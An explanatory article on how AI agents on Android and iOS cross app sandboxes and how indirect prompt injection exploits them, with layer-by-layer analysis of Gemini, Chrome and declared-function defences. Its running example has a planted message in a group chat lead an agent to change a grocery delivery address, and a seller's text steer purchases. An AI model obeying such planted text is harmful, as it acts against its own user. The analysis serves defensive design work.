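# Prompt injection and privilege boundaries for AI agents on mobile operating systems

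## How phones separate apps, and how an agent gets across

An AI phone agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks in apps for the phone's owner. When the owner asks it to book a table or answer a message, the agent opens the right apps, reads what they show and presses the buttons. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text where the agent will read it, and the agent follows the text as though the owner had written it.

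The strong security design of Android and iOS, which together run nearly all phones, isolates each app. By default, other apps cannot read its data or press its buttons. An agent confined to one app would be of little use, but letting it work across apps removes some of this protection. Engineers disagree about what should replace it: safeguards around an agent that uses the screen as a person does, functions that apps declare for agents to call, or an operating system that checks every step.

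### Android: every app a separate user

A bank's app, a game from an unknown studio and a messaging app share a phone's processor, screen and owner, but their developers have no reason to trust one another. On a traditional desktop system, a program runs with all the authority of the person who started it, so ransomware can encrypt every file in that person's account without breaking any of the operating system's rules. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), which gives this ransomware example, is the paper in which Google engineers first wrote down the design that Android had followed informally since its early versions. It states that Android apps are "not considered to be fully authorized agents for user actions". That statement was written with ordinary apps in mind, but a phone agent needs more or less full authority to act for the user.

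Android treats each app as a separate user. It builds on the rules that Linux, its kernel, uses to keep people who share a computer out of one another's files. According to Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, Android assigns each app its own user ID (UID) and runs it in its own process. If app A tries to read app B's data or dial a number without permission, the kernel blocks it because A's UID lacks the privilege. Engineers call this isolation the app sandbox. Android Open Source Project's *9.2. UID and Process Isolation*, part of the compatibility rules for Android devices, requires phone makers to support it.

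File permissions of this kind let a file's owner open it to everybody, and careless developers did so. Android therefore adds mandatory access control, a system-wide policy that the kernel enforces and individual apps cannot override. It does this through SELinux, a security extension to Linux. In Android 5, SELinux separated apps from the system but left all third-party apps in one shared category. Since Android 9, each ordinary app written for that version or later runs in its own SELinux sandbox and can no longer make its data readable to the whole phone.

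An app has to request access to anything outside its compartment. In an example from Mayrhofer and colleagues, an app calls the location service, which checks whether the calling UID holds the location permission. The check doesn't consider why the app made the call or whose idea it was. This hardly matters for an ordinary app, because the developer is responsible for the app's code.

These mechanisms serve a broader rule that Mayrhofer and colleagues call multi-party consent, under which an action should go ahead only if the user, the developer and the platform all agree. For example, when a user sends a photo from one app to another, the user consents by picking the receiving app from a menu. The developer of the first app consents by offering the photo, and the developer of the second by accepting it. The platform carries the photo across and makes sure that the receiving app gets nothing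 else through the same link. On a phone that an employer manages, the employer must also agree, through the policy it sets.

The paper concedes that this gives users less power than they have on a desktop, but argues that in exchange it protects them from their own mistakes, because nobody can trick a user into giving an app the data of all the others if no app can act with the user's full privileges. An agent with broad privileges puts that protection at risk again.

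Users mostly express their consent through permissions, and the paper sorts these into five classes of rising severity.

| Class | How an app obtains it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Automatically, at installation | Learning that the phone has finished starting up |
| Runtime | The user accepts a prompt while using the app | Location, camera, microphone |
| Special access | The user finds the app in the system settings and switches the right on | Drawing over other apps, reading notifications, installing packages |
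| Privileged | The phone's maker lists a pre-installed app in the system image | Changing secure settings, carrier billing |
| Signature | The app carries a signature from the same key as the component that defines the permission; for system permissions, that is the platform's own key | Configuring network interfaces, sending input to any app |

The most important division for agents is between the third and fourth rows. An independent developer can get anything in the first three rows by persuading the user, but only the phone maker can grant the platform's own privileged or signature permissions.

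### iOS: the same walls, fewer doors

iOS achieves a similar separation with a sandbox policy instead of the per-app user IDs that Android uses. All third-party apps run as the same unprivileged user, called "mobile". According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each app gets a home directory at a random location and can neither read other apps' files nor make changes to the device. An app that needs rights beyond its sandbox must hold entitlements, which are entries in its digital signature that nobody can alter after signing.

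Outside the European Union, Apple also requires all apps to come from its App Store, where developers must identify themselves and apps must pass automated and human review. Android deliberately lets users install software from anywhere, which is one reason Mayrhofer and colleagues assume that hostile code will end up running on the phone.

For agents, the larger difference between iOS and Android is in what one app can do to another. An iOS app can reach outside its own compartment only through services that Apple provides. Y-Security's *iOS Platform Overview*, a copy of a guide for security testers, notes that iOS offers very few channels between apps, while Android offers many, and counts this as an advantage for iOS because attackers have less to exploit. iOS has no general facility that lets an independent developer's app read another app's screen and press its buttons. Apple's own screen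 reader can do this, but outside developers cannot ship a competing one. An independent agent on an iPhone therefore depends on the access that Apple and other developers choose to offer, whereas on Android it can often read and operate other apps without their developers' cooperation.

### The sanctioned crossings

Completely isolated apps would make a phone tedious to use, so Android provides several official ways for apps to interact. Mayrhofer and colleagues list seven threats from untrusted apps, including reading content from other apps' interfaces and injecting input into them. A screen agent routinely does both, because it reads the display and taps, swipes and types as a person would. It differs from malware in its purpose, which Android cannot check. Android can only control which apps may use each way of interacting with others.

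Messages between apps are the least risky way for an agent to cross from one app to another. An Android app can send an intent, which asks another app to do something such as open a document, or it can publish chosen data through an interface called a content provider. Any app may use these channels, but they expose only what the other app's developer chooses to offer, so the damage stays small unless that developer offers too much.

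An overlay is a window that one app draws on top of another, such as the floating bubbles in some chat apps. Google's *Permissions on Android* cites drawing over other apps as an example of the particularly powerful actions that special permissions protect, and the user has to turn this permission on in settings. An overlay doesn't let an app read what is underneath, but the app can use it to deceive the user. It can imitate a bank's login page, or cover a button with a picture of a different button to get a tap that the user meant for something else.

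An ordinary app can ask to record the display, and Android asks the user to approve the request in a system dialog. If the user agrees, the app receives an image of the display, which can include notifications unrelated to the reason for recording. Developers can make screenshots of a window fail by marking it with FLAG_SECURE. Zou, Guo and colleagues (*Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, 2026) tested Doubao Mobile Assistant, a phone agent from ByteDance, and found that the flag kept it from capturing protected screens. The flag protects entire windows, so a developer cannot use it to show an agent the price and hide the card number in the same window.

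Accessibility services give an agent broader access to other apps. They exist because a blind person needs software that can read any app's screen aloud and press its buttons. Google's *AccessibilityService* describes programs that run in the background, receive a notice whenever the interface changes, and can request the ability to query the content of the active window. That content arrives as an accessibility tree, a structured list of text, buttons and their descriptions, some of which a sighted user never sees. Any developer can write and distribute such a service, according to Google's *Create your own accessibility service (Views)*.

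An accessibility service must require the BIND_ACCESSIBILITY_SERVICE permission from whatever connects to it. Android's source code lists this permission at signature level, so only the system can connect. This protects the service from other apps but doesn't limit who may write such a service. The user must enable the service in settings, and that one consent covers every app on the phone, though the developers of those apps have no say.

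Android makes such exceptions deliberately. A VPN app can monitor other apps' network traffic without their developers' agreement, which Mayrhofer and colleagues justify by the large benefit to users and their clear consent. Accessibility services have at least as good a case for an exception. They have also been abused, and the same paper cites this abuse in explaining why Google has restricted them over the years. MITRE's *Input Injection*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, includes malware called Zen that simulated clicks on advertisements and on system prompts to create new Google accounts. The entry advises employers to allow only an explicit list of accessibility services on the phones they manage, and everyone else to be suspicious of apps that ask for accessibility access.

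Google has responded by restricting how apps in its Play store use the accessibility interface. An older version of its policy already said that assistants and automation tools do not count as accessibility tools and must get the user's consent through a prominent notice in the app. In October 2025, Google (2025) announced more explicit wording, effective January 28, 2026, that bars apps from using the interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions". Google said such apps could change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. The policy still permits automation that follows a fixed script written by a human. It appears to ban language-model agents, whatever their purpose, but only as a condition for listing in Google Play. The operating system does not enforce it, so a user who installs an agent from elsewhere can still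 switch on its accessibility service.

The Android Debug Bridge (ADB) is a developer tool that lets a computer control a connected phone. The owner must first turn on developer options and approve the computer. A program on the computer can then take screenshots, start apps, and send taps and keystrokes to whatever is on the screen. Google built ADB for testing software, where such broad access is useful.

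The last way across the boundary between apps is the INJECT_EVENTS permission, which ADB's command shell holds and uses to send taps. According to the Android Open Source Project, this permission lets its holder put key presses and touches into the event stream and deliver them to any window, and is "Not for use by third-party applications". Its protection level is signature. Android once let any app inject events into its own windows without the permission. Pradhan removed that exception in *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission*, and noted that the system and the shell hold the permission. A companion change, the Android Open Source Project's *Add tests for input injection from various sources*, makes it possible to test that an app without the permission cannot inject anything. An engineer who signs as Jimmy later added a separate permission for keystrokes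 alone in *Add INJECT_KEY_EVENTS permission*. Its protection level is slightly lower, so a phone maker can grant it to a pre-installed app that lacks the platform's own signature. Keystrokes sent with it can still reach any window on any display.

### How an agent works, and its four routes

A user planning dinner with friends might tell her agent to read the message thread about it and add the ingredients to the cart in her grocery app.

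The agent works in a loop of observing, reasoning and acting. It opens the messaging app and takes a screenshot, fetches the accessibility tree, or does both. It passes this to a language model, together with the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model outputs one next action, such as scrolling up to see earlier messages. The agent's software performs that action, the screen changes, and the loop starts again. After some rounds, the agent has a list of ingredients, and the model's next output is to open the grocery app and search for tomatoes. The loop ends when the model outputs that the task is complete.

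The security problem begins at the reasoning step. The model works from its context window, the single sequence of text and images it takes as input. The user's request sits there alongside her friends' messages and the grocery app's product descriptions. Zou and colleagues call this context mixing and contrast it with process isolation in an ordinary operating system, which puts hard boundaries between programs' memory. The context window has no such boundaries. Software can label the parts, but the model processes those labels as part of the same input.

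An agent needs access to other apps to observe and act, and there are four main ways to get it. The first, ADB, works well for researchers, who already have a computer beside the phone and don't mind the developer settings, but it suits consumers badly. The second is an accessibility service, which runs on the phone itself and needs only the user's approval, but conflicts with Google Play's rules. Zou and colleagues place AutoGLM and Mobile-Agent, two agents from the research literature, among those that depend on either ADB or an accessibility service.

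The third is system integration, in which the phone's maker builds the agent into the operating system or gives a partner's agent permissions that only a maker can grant. Doubao Mobile Assistant and Honor's YOYO work this way. Zou and colleagues found that Doubao's permissions include INJECT_EVENTS and one for reading the contents of the display directly. Such an agent does not need to ask for an accessibility service. It can also run an app on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software, while the user does something else.

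The fourth route, declared functions, is the only one that doesn't use the screen. An app's developer declares an action, such as adding an item to a cart, that agents can call with typed arguments, such as the product and quantity. Android's version is AppFunctions, and Apple's is App Intents. An agent using this route can do only what developers have declared.

Who decides whether an agent gets access depends on the route. The user decides with ADB and accessibility, and the phone maker largely decides with system integration. With declared functions, each app's developer has a say again. On the three routes that go through the screen, the developer of the grocery app may not know that an agent is using it. Zou and colleagues point out that no standard lets an agent prove to an app what it is, so the app cannot reliably tell an agent's tap from a person's. Some apps respond by treating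 all automated input as malware.

The same paper objects that a screen agent needs far more access than its task requires. To order groceries, it has to see the entire display, including any bank notification that arrives, and it can press every button in every app it can reach. The paper calls the use of the screen as an interface the root of "a complete security failure". That is strong language from a paper proposing a replacement operating system, and it ignores the differences between routes. But the point about excess access is hard to dispute, because none of the sanctioned routes between apps can limit an agent's access to a single task, such as one shopping trip.

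### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose one of the messages in the dinner thread contains an instruction to change the delivery address in the grocery app. Perhaps a stranger in a large group chat wrote it, or somebody who has taken over a friend's account. The user doesn't notice it among forty others, but the agent reads every message. The model treats the instruction as part of its task, so the agent changes the address and the groceries go to another house.

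In indirect prompt injection, an AI system reads instructions hidden in content it is working with and follows them as if its user had given them. Greshake and colleagues brought the term into use in 2023. The attacker does not type to the system, as in a direct attack, and needs no access to the agent or even the phone, only a way to get text in front of the agent. Phones are full of untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that its user did not write or approve as an instruction, such as web pages, notifications and other apps' screens.

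If the agent runs as an accessibility service, Android permits every step it takes in the hijacked order. The agent can read the thread because the user enabled the service, and it can open the grocery app because a launch request is one of the ordinary messages between apps. It then taps its way to the account page, types a new address and saves it, all under the same accessibility grant. The kernel doesn't block any of this because the agent never touches the grocery app's private files. The grocery company's server receives a well-formed request from a logged-in customer.

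The consent rule doesn't prevent this either. The user consented to the agent, perhaps weeks ago, the developer built a form for changing the address, and the platform passed the taps along. Each agreed to something much more general than sending this order to that house, and Android has no later step that asks them to approve the particular case.

The published threat model does not cover this problem either. Mayrhofer and colleagues include untrusted content among the dangers to a phone, but they mean malformed files that exploit bugs in the software that opens them, and the misuse of identifiers such as phone numbers. Neither category includes a well-formed message that can do harm only through its meaning. This version of the threat model dates from December 2020, when hardly any software on a phone could have acted on such a message.

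Norm Hardy described the underlying pattern in 1988 and called it the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program with more authority than its caller that is tricked into using that authority on the caller's behalf. Hardy's example was a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had the right to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file asked the compiler to save debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system allowed the write, as designed, because it checked the compiler's rights and not the user's.

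In 2011, Felt and colleagues described an earlier example of this pattern on Android, called permission re-delegation, in which an app that holds a permission performs a privileged task for an app that lacks it. For example, a settings app with a carelessly exposed switch could turn on the phone's GPS for any app that asked. Android's documentation also mentions confused deputies as one result of letting apps leave their files open to everyone, which Android has since forbidden for newer apps.

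Zou and colleagues apply the term to phone agents, and it fits. The agent is the deputy, the user's accessibility grant is its authority, and whoever wrote the message is the caller. The agent's case is worse than the older ones in one respect, because it receives requests and information through the same input. Hardy's compiler and the settings app each took requests through a defined input, a file name or a message between apps, where a programmer could add a check. The agent learns what its user wants done partly by reading. It ought to act on "We need two tins of tomatoes" in a friend's message, but the sentence about the delivery address arrives in the same thread and the same format.

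Felt and colleagues proposed a remedy for Android in which the system reduces an app's permissions when it receives a message from a less privileged app, to match the sender's. This would not protect against the dinner message, because it reaches the agent through a legitimate messaging app and its author has no UID on the phone for the system to look up. Designers could extend the idea so that an agent loses its privileges when it reads any text from outside. But after reading the thread, as the user asked, the agent could no longer put anything in the cart.

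## Guarding an agent that works through the screen

Google lets the agent keep its privileges after it has read the thread, and relies on several checks to prevent harm. Since March 2026, Google's AI assistant, Gemini, has been able to operate other companies' apps in this way on some Android phones. Google calls the feature screen automation or task automation, and still labels it a beta.

The main argument for working through the screen is that app developers don't have to do anything to support it. An agent can use the search box and cart button in a grocery app whose developer has never thought about agents. In *The Intelligent OS*, McCullough (2026), a Google vice president responsible for Android development products, promised Android developers "agentic reach with zero code". He wrote that functions declared by apps give developers more control, but that not every interaction has such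 an integration yet. Gemini likewise uses the screen only when it can't do a task through a direct connection to an app. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, nevertheless found third-party apps less frustrating to use through the screen than through those connections.

The phone's owner can also watch the agent scroll through an app, whereas she wouldn't see a function call. She already knows what the buttons do, so she needs no special knowledge to step in.

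Another argument is that when defenses are layered, no single check has to be perfect. In a June post about Gemini, Google (2025) described combining a model trained to resist planted instructions with separate models that detect them and safeguards in the surrounding system. Google argued that together these make an attack harder, more expensive and more complex. Suppose that three checks each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but if the wording that gets past one check also gets past the others, the figure stays near one in ten. The value of a layer therefore depends heavily on what it relies on, particularly whether it relies on the same model that read the attacker's text.

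### From the request to the checkout page

Gemini works through an Android framework called Computer Control. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, an assistant can use the framework only if the phone's maker has preloaded it and it holds the privileged permission ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL. Android Authority adds that the developer must have signed the assistant with a certificate that the operating system already lists. These requirements shut out malware, but also any legitimate competitor of Google's that has no phone maker as a partner.

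When the user asks for her dinner ingredients, the assistant requests a session and names up to six apps it wants to operate. Android allows one session at a time. The system shows a permission dialog the first time the assistant tries to use an app, and Singh had to approve each app separately. Google's help page for the feature, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, also describes a general setting with the options "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". Singh could not find this setting in Gemini on his Pixel 10, although the feature worked. In a test version of Android 16, 9to5Google found a screen automation permission among the special access rights that users switch on in the system settings. The Google app was the only app listed under it.

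"Ask every time" improves on the single, permanent consent that an accessibility service receives, but the user still decides only whether Gemini may operate apps, not what it may do inside them.

Google also limits which apps Gemini can operate. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found the list that Google's servers send to phones. Each entry pairs an app's package name, its unique identifier on Android, with its signing certificate. A counterfeit grocery app can copy the package name but lacks the real developer's key, so Gemini will not operate it. The feature started in March with six apps. On the stable version of Android 17, the list held 106 apps on November 10, 2026, and 114 two days later, when an experimental version had a further 20. Since the list comes from a server, Google could presumably remove an app as quickly as it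 adds one if attackers began to plant text in it.

The list qualifies the claim about zero code, because Google has to choose an app even though its developer doesn't have to do anything. In India, Gemini can order through Zomato and Blinkit but not through their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. Microsoft Word and Outlook are on the list, but Siddiqui reports that Gemini cannot yet automate them.

Once the user agrees, Android opens the grocery app on a virtual display, which Google's help page calls a "virtual phone environment". The assistant takes screenshots of the app and sends it taps, swipes and text. According to Android Authority, if the user wants to look, Android mirrors this display on a second one, where she can watch and touch the app without disrupting the automation.

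This arrangement partly answers the objection by Zou and colleagues that a screen agent sees everything. Google says in its launch announcement, *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), that Gemini can reach only a limited set of apps and not the rest of the device. A bank app that the user has open should therefore stay out of the agent's screenshots. But the grocery app on the virtual phone runs with the user's real account, saved addresses and order history, so any changes the agent makes there affect the real account.

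Before starting, Gemini may ask for details. It then draws up a plan, which the user can correct and, where necessary, confirm, and works through the task in the loop of observing, reasoning and acting. The app runs on the phone, but 9to5Google's *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits* reports that processing in the cloud determines where to scroll, tap and type. Google says Gemini's design restricts it to the apps and actions relevant to the task. The framework enforces the limit on apps, but Google doesn't explain what enforces the limit on actions, or whether any software compares the agent's taps with the plan the user approved.

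The agent should stop at certain points. Google has Gemini hand some steps over to the user and ask for her approval before others. She may have to take control to enter a password or payment details, sign in, create an account or finalize a transaction. Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation before it sends a message, for example to a driver, or changes details such as a delivery address. Singh and Siddiqui each used Gemini to order food, with no attack under way, and both times it left the payment to the user.

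Android's own code displays the permission dialog, whatever the model has read. Google's wording for the pause is less certain: "may pause" and "aims to ask". This suggests that the pause depends at least partly on a model recognizing that it has reached a sensitive step. Google's own examples of what a malicious instruction could achieve include placing an order without the user's confirmation.

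Throughout the task, the user can open a live view, take control or stop the agent. If she goes elsewhere on the phone, a notification chip that she cannot dismiss stays at the top of the screen.

### Shipped and promised

Google released all of these parts in 2026, but only for certain phones and countries. Android Central's *Gemini on the Pixel 10 can now handle tasks* reported that task automation came first to Samsung's Galaxy S26 series in the United States and Korea, and later in March to the Pixel 10 series in the United States. It then became part of Gemini Intelligence, a larger set of AI features built into Android. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Gemini Intelligence reached the Pixel 11 and Samsung's Galaxy S26 series, Z Fold8, Z Fold8 Ultra and Z Flip8 over the summer. On November 10, Google extended task automation to the United Kingdom,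 India and Japan, and added the Pixel 10 series and Motorola's Signature 27 to Gemini Intelligence, with American pre-orders for the Motorola opening on November 19.

Users must be adults, and a June version of the help page also excludes work and school accounts. Android itself gives employers some protection. According to Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise*, it blocks agents by default from automating apps inside a work profile, which keeps an employer's apps and data separate.

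Google had promised other protections but not yet delivered them. In May 2026, its *Android's Agentic Future* set out three security principles for Gemini Intelligence: explicit user control, comprehensive data protection and operational transparency. For user control, Google said people would be able to turn on automation for individual apps in their settings "later this year". For data protection, it said it was building new safeguards against prompt injection into Android, "similar to the protections already found in Chrome's auto browse feature". For transparency, it said the Privacy Dashboard, an Android page that shows which apps have used sensitive permissions, would "soon" list the AI assistants active in the last 24 hours and the apps they used.

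By the end of August, the activity record was only an empty "Agents" page in the privacy settings of a test version, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026). The article also notes that neither the dashboard's AI view nor Android Halo, a planned indicator for agents at work, was out. Google's year-end round-up of Android security, *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*, covers scam calls, USB protection and much else, but mentions neither the assistant history nor the injection safeguards. That omission doesn't prove that neither had shipped, but anyone assessing these phones in late 2026 should treat both as plans.

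The data protection principle also rests on technologies such as Private Compute Core, an isolated part of Android for processing sensitive data. Google describes using them for data from features that act unprompted, such as suggestions. Privacy Guides complained in *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections* (2026) that it was unclear which technology protects which feature. Whichever features they cover, these technologies keep outsiders from reading the data but don't stop an agent from obeying instructions in it.

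### The model for Android: Chrome's agent

Google says it is modelling the Android safeguards on the design of auto browse, a Chrome feature in which Gemini carries out tasks on websites, and it has published far more about the Chrome design. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) starts from the premise that a model exposed to web content is "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection. Google trains the model on known attacks and directs it to prefer the user's instructions to anything on the page. It assumes that these defences will sometimes fail, so it places two further checks outside the model that reads the page.

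The main model, the planner, reads the page and proposes a next step, such as clicking a button. Before Chrome carries out the step, a second model, which Parker calls the User Alignment Critic, compares it with the user's goal and approves or rejects it. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and none of the unfiltered page content, so an attacker's text on the page cannot reach it directly. If the critic rejects a step, it returns feedback and the planner tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can hand the task back to the user.

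The critic is itself built with Gemini, so it would normally be expected to share the planner's weaknesses. Keeping the page away from it makes its mistakes less likely to coincide with the planner's, but it must then judge an action without the context that would explain it. The separation is also not quite complete, because a hijacked planner still chooses the action that the critic reviews.

The check on sites builds on the way browsers separate websites by origin, which is roughly the site's address, so that a page from one origin cannot read a page from another. An agent that works across sites undoes this separation, just as a phone agent undoes the app sandbox. Chrome therefore gives each task two sets of origins, one that the agent can only read and one that it can both read and act on. A gating function, which also never sees web content, decides whether a new origin is relevant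 to the task before the planner can use it. If the user wants a recipe's ingredients in her cart, the recipe site belongs in the read-only set and the grocery site in the writable one. A hijacked agent could then neither open her webmail nor post on the recipe site.

Chrome can apply this within a single page. Advertisements often come from a different origin than the page around them, so Chrome can leave them out of the model's input. Parker says Google's first version tracked only the writable set.

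Some other checks don't use a model. Chrome compares addresses with a list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical sites, and asks the user before the agent visits one. If the model composes a web address, Chrome allows it only if it is a known public address, because a hijacked model could leak private data by putting it in the address. A classifier also examines every page for planted instructions, and the agent is meant to pause before making purchases or sending messages. Google attacks the whole system with automatically generated malicious sites and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach. Parker doesn't report how often those attacks succeed, so the case for the design depends on its structure rather than on test results. Published measurements of other agents give some indication of how often the planner itself is likely to fail.

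On a phone, the nearest equivalent of an origin is an app, identified by the package name and certificate in Google's list. Computer Control already confines a session to a set of such apps, but its documentation describes only one kind of access, which lets the assistant both capture an app's screen and send it input. There is no read-only category for an app the agent only needs to read, such as a messaging app that contains a list of ingredients.

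An app is also a coarser unit than an origin. A grocery app may display its own buttons, a seller's product description, a customer's review and an advertisement on one screen, and the agent receives them all in one screenshot. Android can identify which app drew the screen but not who wrote each sentence on it. To carry over Chrome's ability to leave out parts of a page, Google would need a way to mark the equivalent parts of an app's screen. It has said only that the new protections will be similar to Chrome's.

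### The changed address, layer by layer

The table shows what happens to the instruction planted in the dinner thread at each of Gemini's layers and at the two Chrome checks, assuming Android gets similar checks.

| Layer | Could it stop the changed address? |
|---|---|
| Permission to automate the grocery app | No. The user grants it so that the agent can fill the cart. |
| List of allowed apps | Only if the messaging app is missing from it and the agent has no other way to read the thread. |
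| Virtual display | No. The app on it uses the real account. |
| Action plan | Not unless software holds the agent to it. Gemini draws it up before the agent opens the thread. |
| Confirmation before changing details | Yes, if Gemini recognizes the step and the user reads the request. |
| User takes over at payment | Yes for this order, if she checks the address. |
| Live view | Only if she is watching at that moment. |
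| Privacy Dashboard history (announced) | No. It would show afterwards that Gemini had used the grocery app, as she expected. |
| Limit on sites or apps, as in Chrome | No. The grocery app has to be in the writable set. |
| Check on actions, as in Chrome | Probably, because filling a cart does not require a new address. |

The list of allowed apps may give some protection in this case, since Google has concentrated on food, travel and shopping, but it includes some apps in which people message one another, such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. More importantly, the attacker can write inside the grocery app instead of the message thread, as a seller describing his tomatoes or a customer reviewing them. Checking the app's certificate doesn't help, because a genuine app can display text from strangers. Google's help page names in-app content as a possible source of malicious instructions, and Parker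 lists user reviews among the places where they can appear on the web. Limiting which apps the agent can use doesn't stop this version of the attack, because the malicious text and the address form are in the same permitted app.

The remaining defenses are checks on particular actions, and the critic is the most promising of these. It would compare "enter a new delivery address" with "add the ingredients to my cart" and should find no connection. The comparison would be harder for one of Google's own example requests, ordering groceries to "my mom's house", because entering an address is then a legitimate part of the task. A critic that cannot see the page might be unable to tell the mother's address from the attacker's unless it could look up her contact details.

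A seller could also write a product description that merely persuades the agent to buy his tomatoes instead of cheaper ones. The agent would still be adding tomatoes to the cart, as the user requested, so neither the critic nor a confirmation rule for changed details would flag the action. The damage is smaller, but sellers have a motive to try this on every customer who uses an agent.

The pause before payment is the last protection, but by then the agent may already have saved the new address to the account. If the user notices and cancels, the address could remain there, much as Google warns that items may stay in the cart after an abandoned order. Her next order could then go to the wrong house, even if she places it herself. The whole arrangement depends heavily on people noticing a changed line on a checkout page, and how reliably they do so is an empirical question.

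Google says on its help page that the safeguards "don't guarantee protection against all risks" and that monitoring by the user is the most important protection. It advises against using the feature for tasks that involve sensitive information. It also tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, which promised that Gemini would work in the background and leave people free to use their phones. Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps*, written when the warnings first appeared in a test version of the Google app, said close supervision seemed counterproductive for a feature meant to take over routine tasks. Singh watched his agent closely, but he attributed this to the novelty.

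## Letting agents act only through functions that apps declare

The user has to watch Gemini closely because it can reach every form in the grocery app. If it could only add products to the cart, it could not carry out the instruction planted in the dinner thread. Developers can set such a limit by declaring functions, because the agent can call only the functions they declare. Each argument the agent passes must also be of a fixed type, such as a whole number or a date.

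The best argument for replacing taps with these calls is that the people who understand the app decide what an agent may do in it. The grocery company knows that changing the delivery address is riskier than adding another tin of tomatoes, but Android registers both only as taps. In Android Developers' *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, Google tells developers that they are "fully in control" of functions, while the preloaded assistant is in control when it works through the screen.

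A function also limits what passes between the agent and the app. A quantity field that accepts only whole numbers up to 20 cannot carry a sentence. A product search can return just five names and prices, so the agent need not see the advertisements and customer reviews on the same screen. Because the call goes through the operating system, the app receives the identity of the calling program and doesn't have to infer whether a person made the tap. A declared function also gives the grocery app a defined input where a programmer can add a check, as one could have done in Hardy's compiler.

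### AppFunctions on Android

Google's version, AppFunctions, works on Android 16 and later. Google also calls it Android MCP, after the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to tools on servers. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* gives an example similar to the dinner order. The user asks the agent to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent calls one function in the email app to search for the message and another in the shopping-list app to add the items.

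A developer declares a function by marking it in the app's code and describing in plain language what it does and what each argument means. Google's library then generates a file that lists the app's functions. According to Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager*, Android indexes the functions whenever an app changes or the phone starts. An assistant searches this index, and its model reads the descriptions, picks a function and fills in the arguments.

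The assistant sends the call to Android, which decides whether to pass it on. *Android Intelligent OS Core Modules*, by a developer who writes as utzcoz (2026), traces the steps through Android's source code. Android first confirms that the caller is the app it claims to be and may act for this user of the phone, then consults any policy that an employer has set. It also checks that the caller holds the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission and has access to the grocery app, and that the function is switched on. If every check passes, Android connects to the grocery app and gives it the arguments, along with the caller's package name and signing details.

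The function's code runs on the phone inside the grocery app, using that app's data, and the assistant receives only the result. Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions* shows that the result can include access to particular files, so a gallery app could share the pictures of the user's cat without giving access to the rest of her albums.

Android grants the privileged permission EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS only to authorized system assistants. Utzcoz also found a list of approved agents that pairs each agent's package name with its certificate. The list is on by default in code published by the e Foundation, which develops the Android-based system /e/OS. An independent developer's agent can call the functions in its own app but not those in other developers' apps. Declared functions are therefore no more open to outside agents than Computer Control is.

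In the code that utzcoz examined, Android stores a setting for each pair of agent and app, so the user can allow or block an agent's access only for the whole app. The phone can come with access already granted, but the user can override that. Only the app can switch a single function on or off. If a user wants Gemini to fill her grocery cart but never touch her address, the grocery app has to offer that choice. Other e Foundation code keeps the settings screens and request dialogs for this access behind a feature flag. Google may be planning to put them on the "Agents" page that Android Authority found empty in August, since the page's description mentions agents that can take actions within apps.

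Android also keeps a history of function calls for seven days. Utzcoz lists the agent, the app, the time, the duration and a link to the original interaction as parts of each record, but mentions no field for the function or its arguments. Without those fields, the history, like the planned Privacy Dashboard, would not show that an address had changed.

### App Intents on iOS

Apple's App Intents predate the current agents, and developers have used them for years to offer actions to Siri, the Shortcuts app, Spotlight search and widgets. In iOS 27, which Apple scheduled for fall 2026, Siri's model gains the ability to choose actions from several apps and chain them together, as the mobile security company NowSecure explains in *What AppSec Teams Need to Know About App Intents* (2026). Only the system can call these actions directly, not other apps.

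For Siri to use an action in this way, the developer has to fit it to a schema, which is Apple's definition of a common action such as sending a message or deleting a photo. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* demonstrates this with a sample messaging app. The app describes its contacts and messages to the system in a structured form. When the user asks Siri to message one of these contacts, Siri looks up the contact, fills in the recipient and the text, and runs the app's own sending code without opening the app.

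Apple's *App schema domains* lists thirteen areas in which Siri can act on apps this way: audio, calendar, camera, clock, files, mail, maps, messages, notes, phone, photos, reminders and search. Shopping and payments are missing. Siri can put the dinner ingredients on a reminders list, but no schema lets a grocery app give Siri access to its cart. The attack on the delivery address also fails on an iPhone, but only because Siri can't place the order.

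Apple's talk *Secure your app* (2026) explains when Siri asks for confirmation. Each schema includes Apple's assessment of the action's side effects, such as destroying data or sending it elsewhere. Before an action runs, the system combines this assessment with the current state of the phone and asks the user to confirm if the overall risk is high. If the user declines, the app's code never runs. This is firmer than Gemini's "aims to ask", because the system checks the action after the model has chosen it and doesn't depend on the model to request the check. Apple keeps the risk assessments internal, so developers probably can't predict every case in which Siri will ask. An answer in Apple's developer forum, *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, adds that developers can configure confirmations themselves for certain situations.

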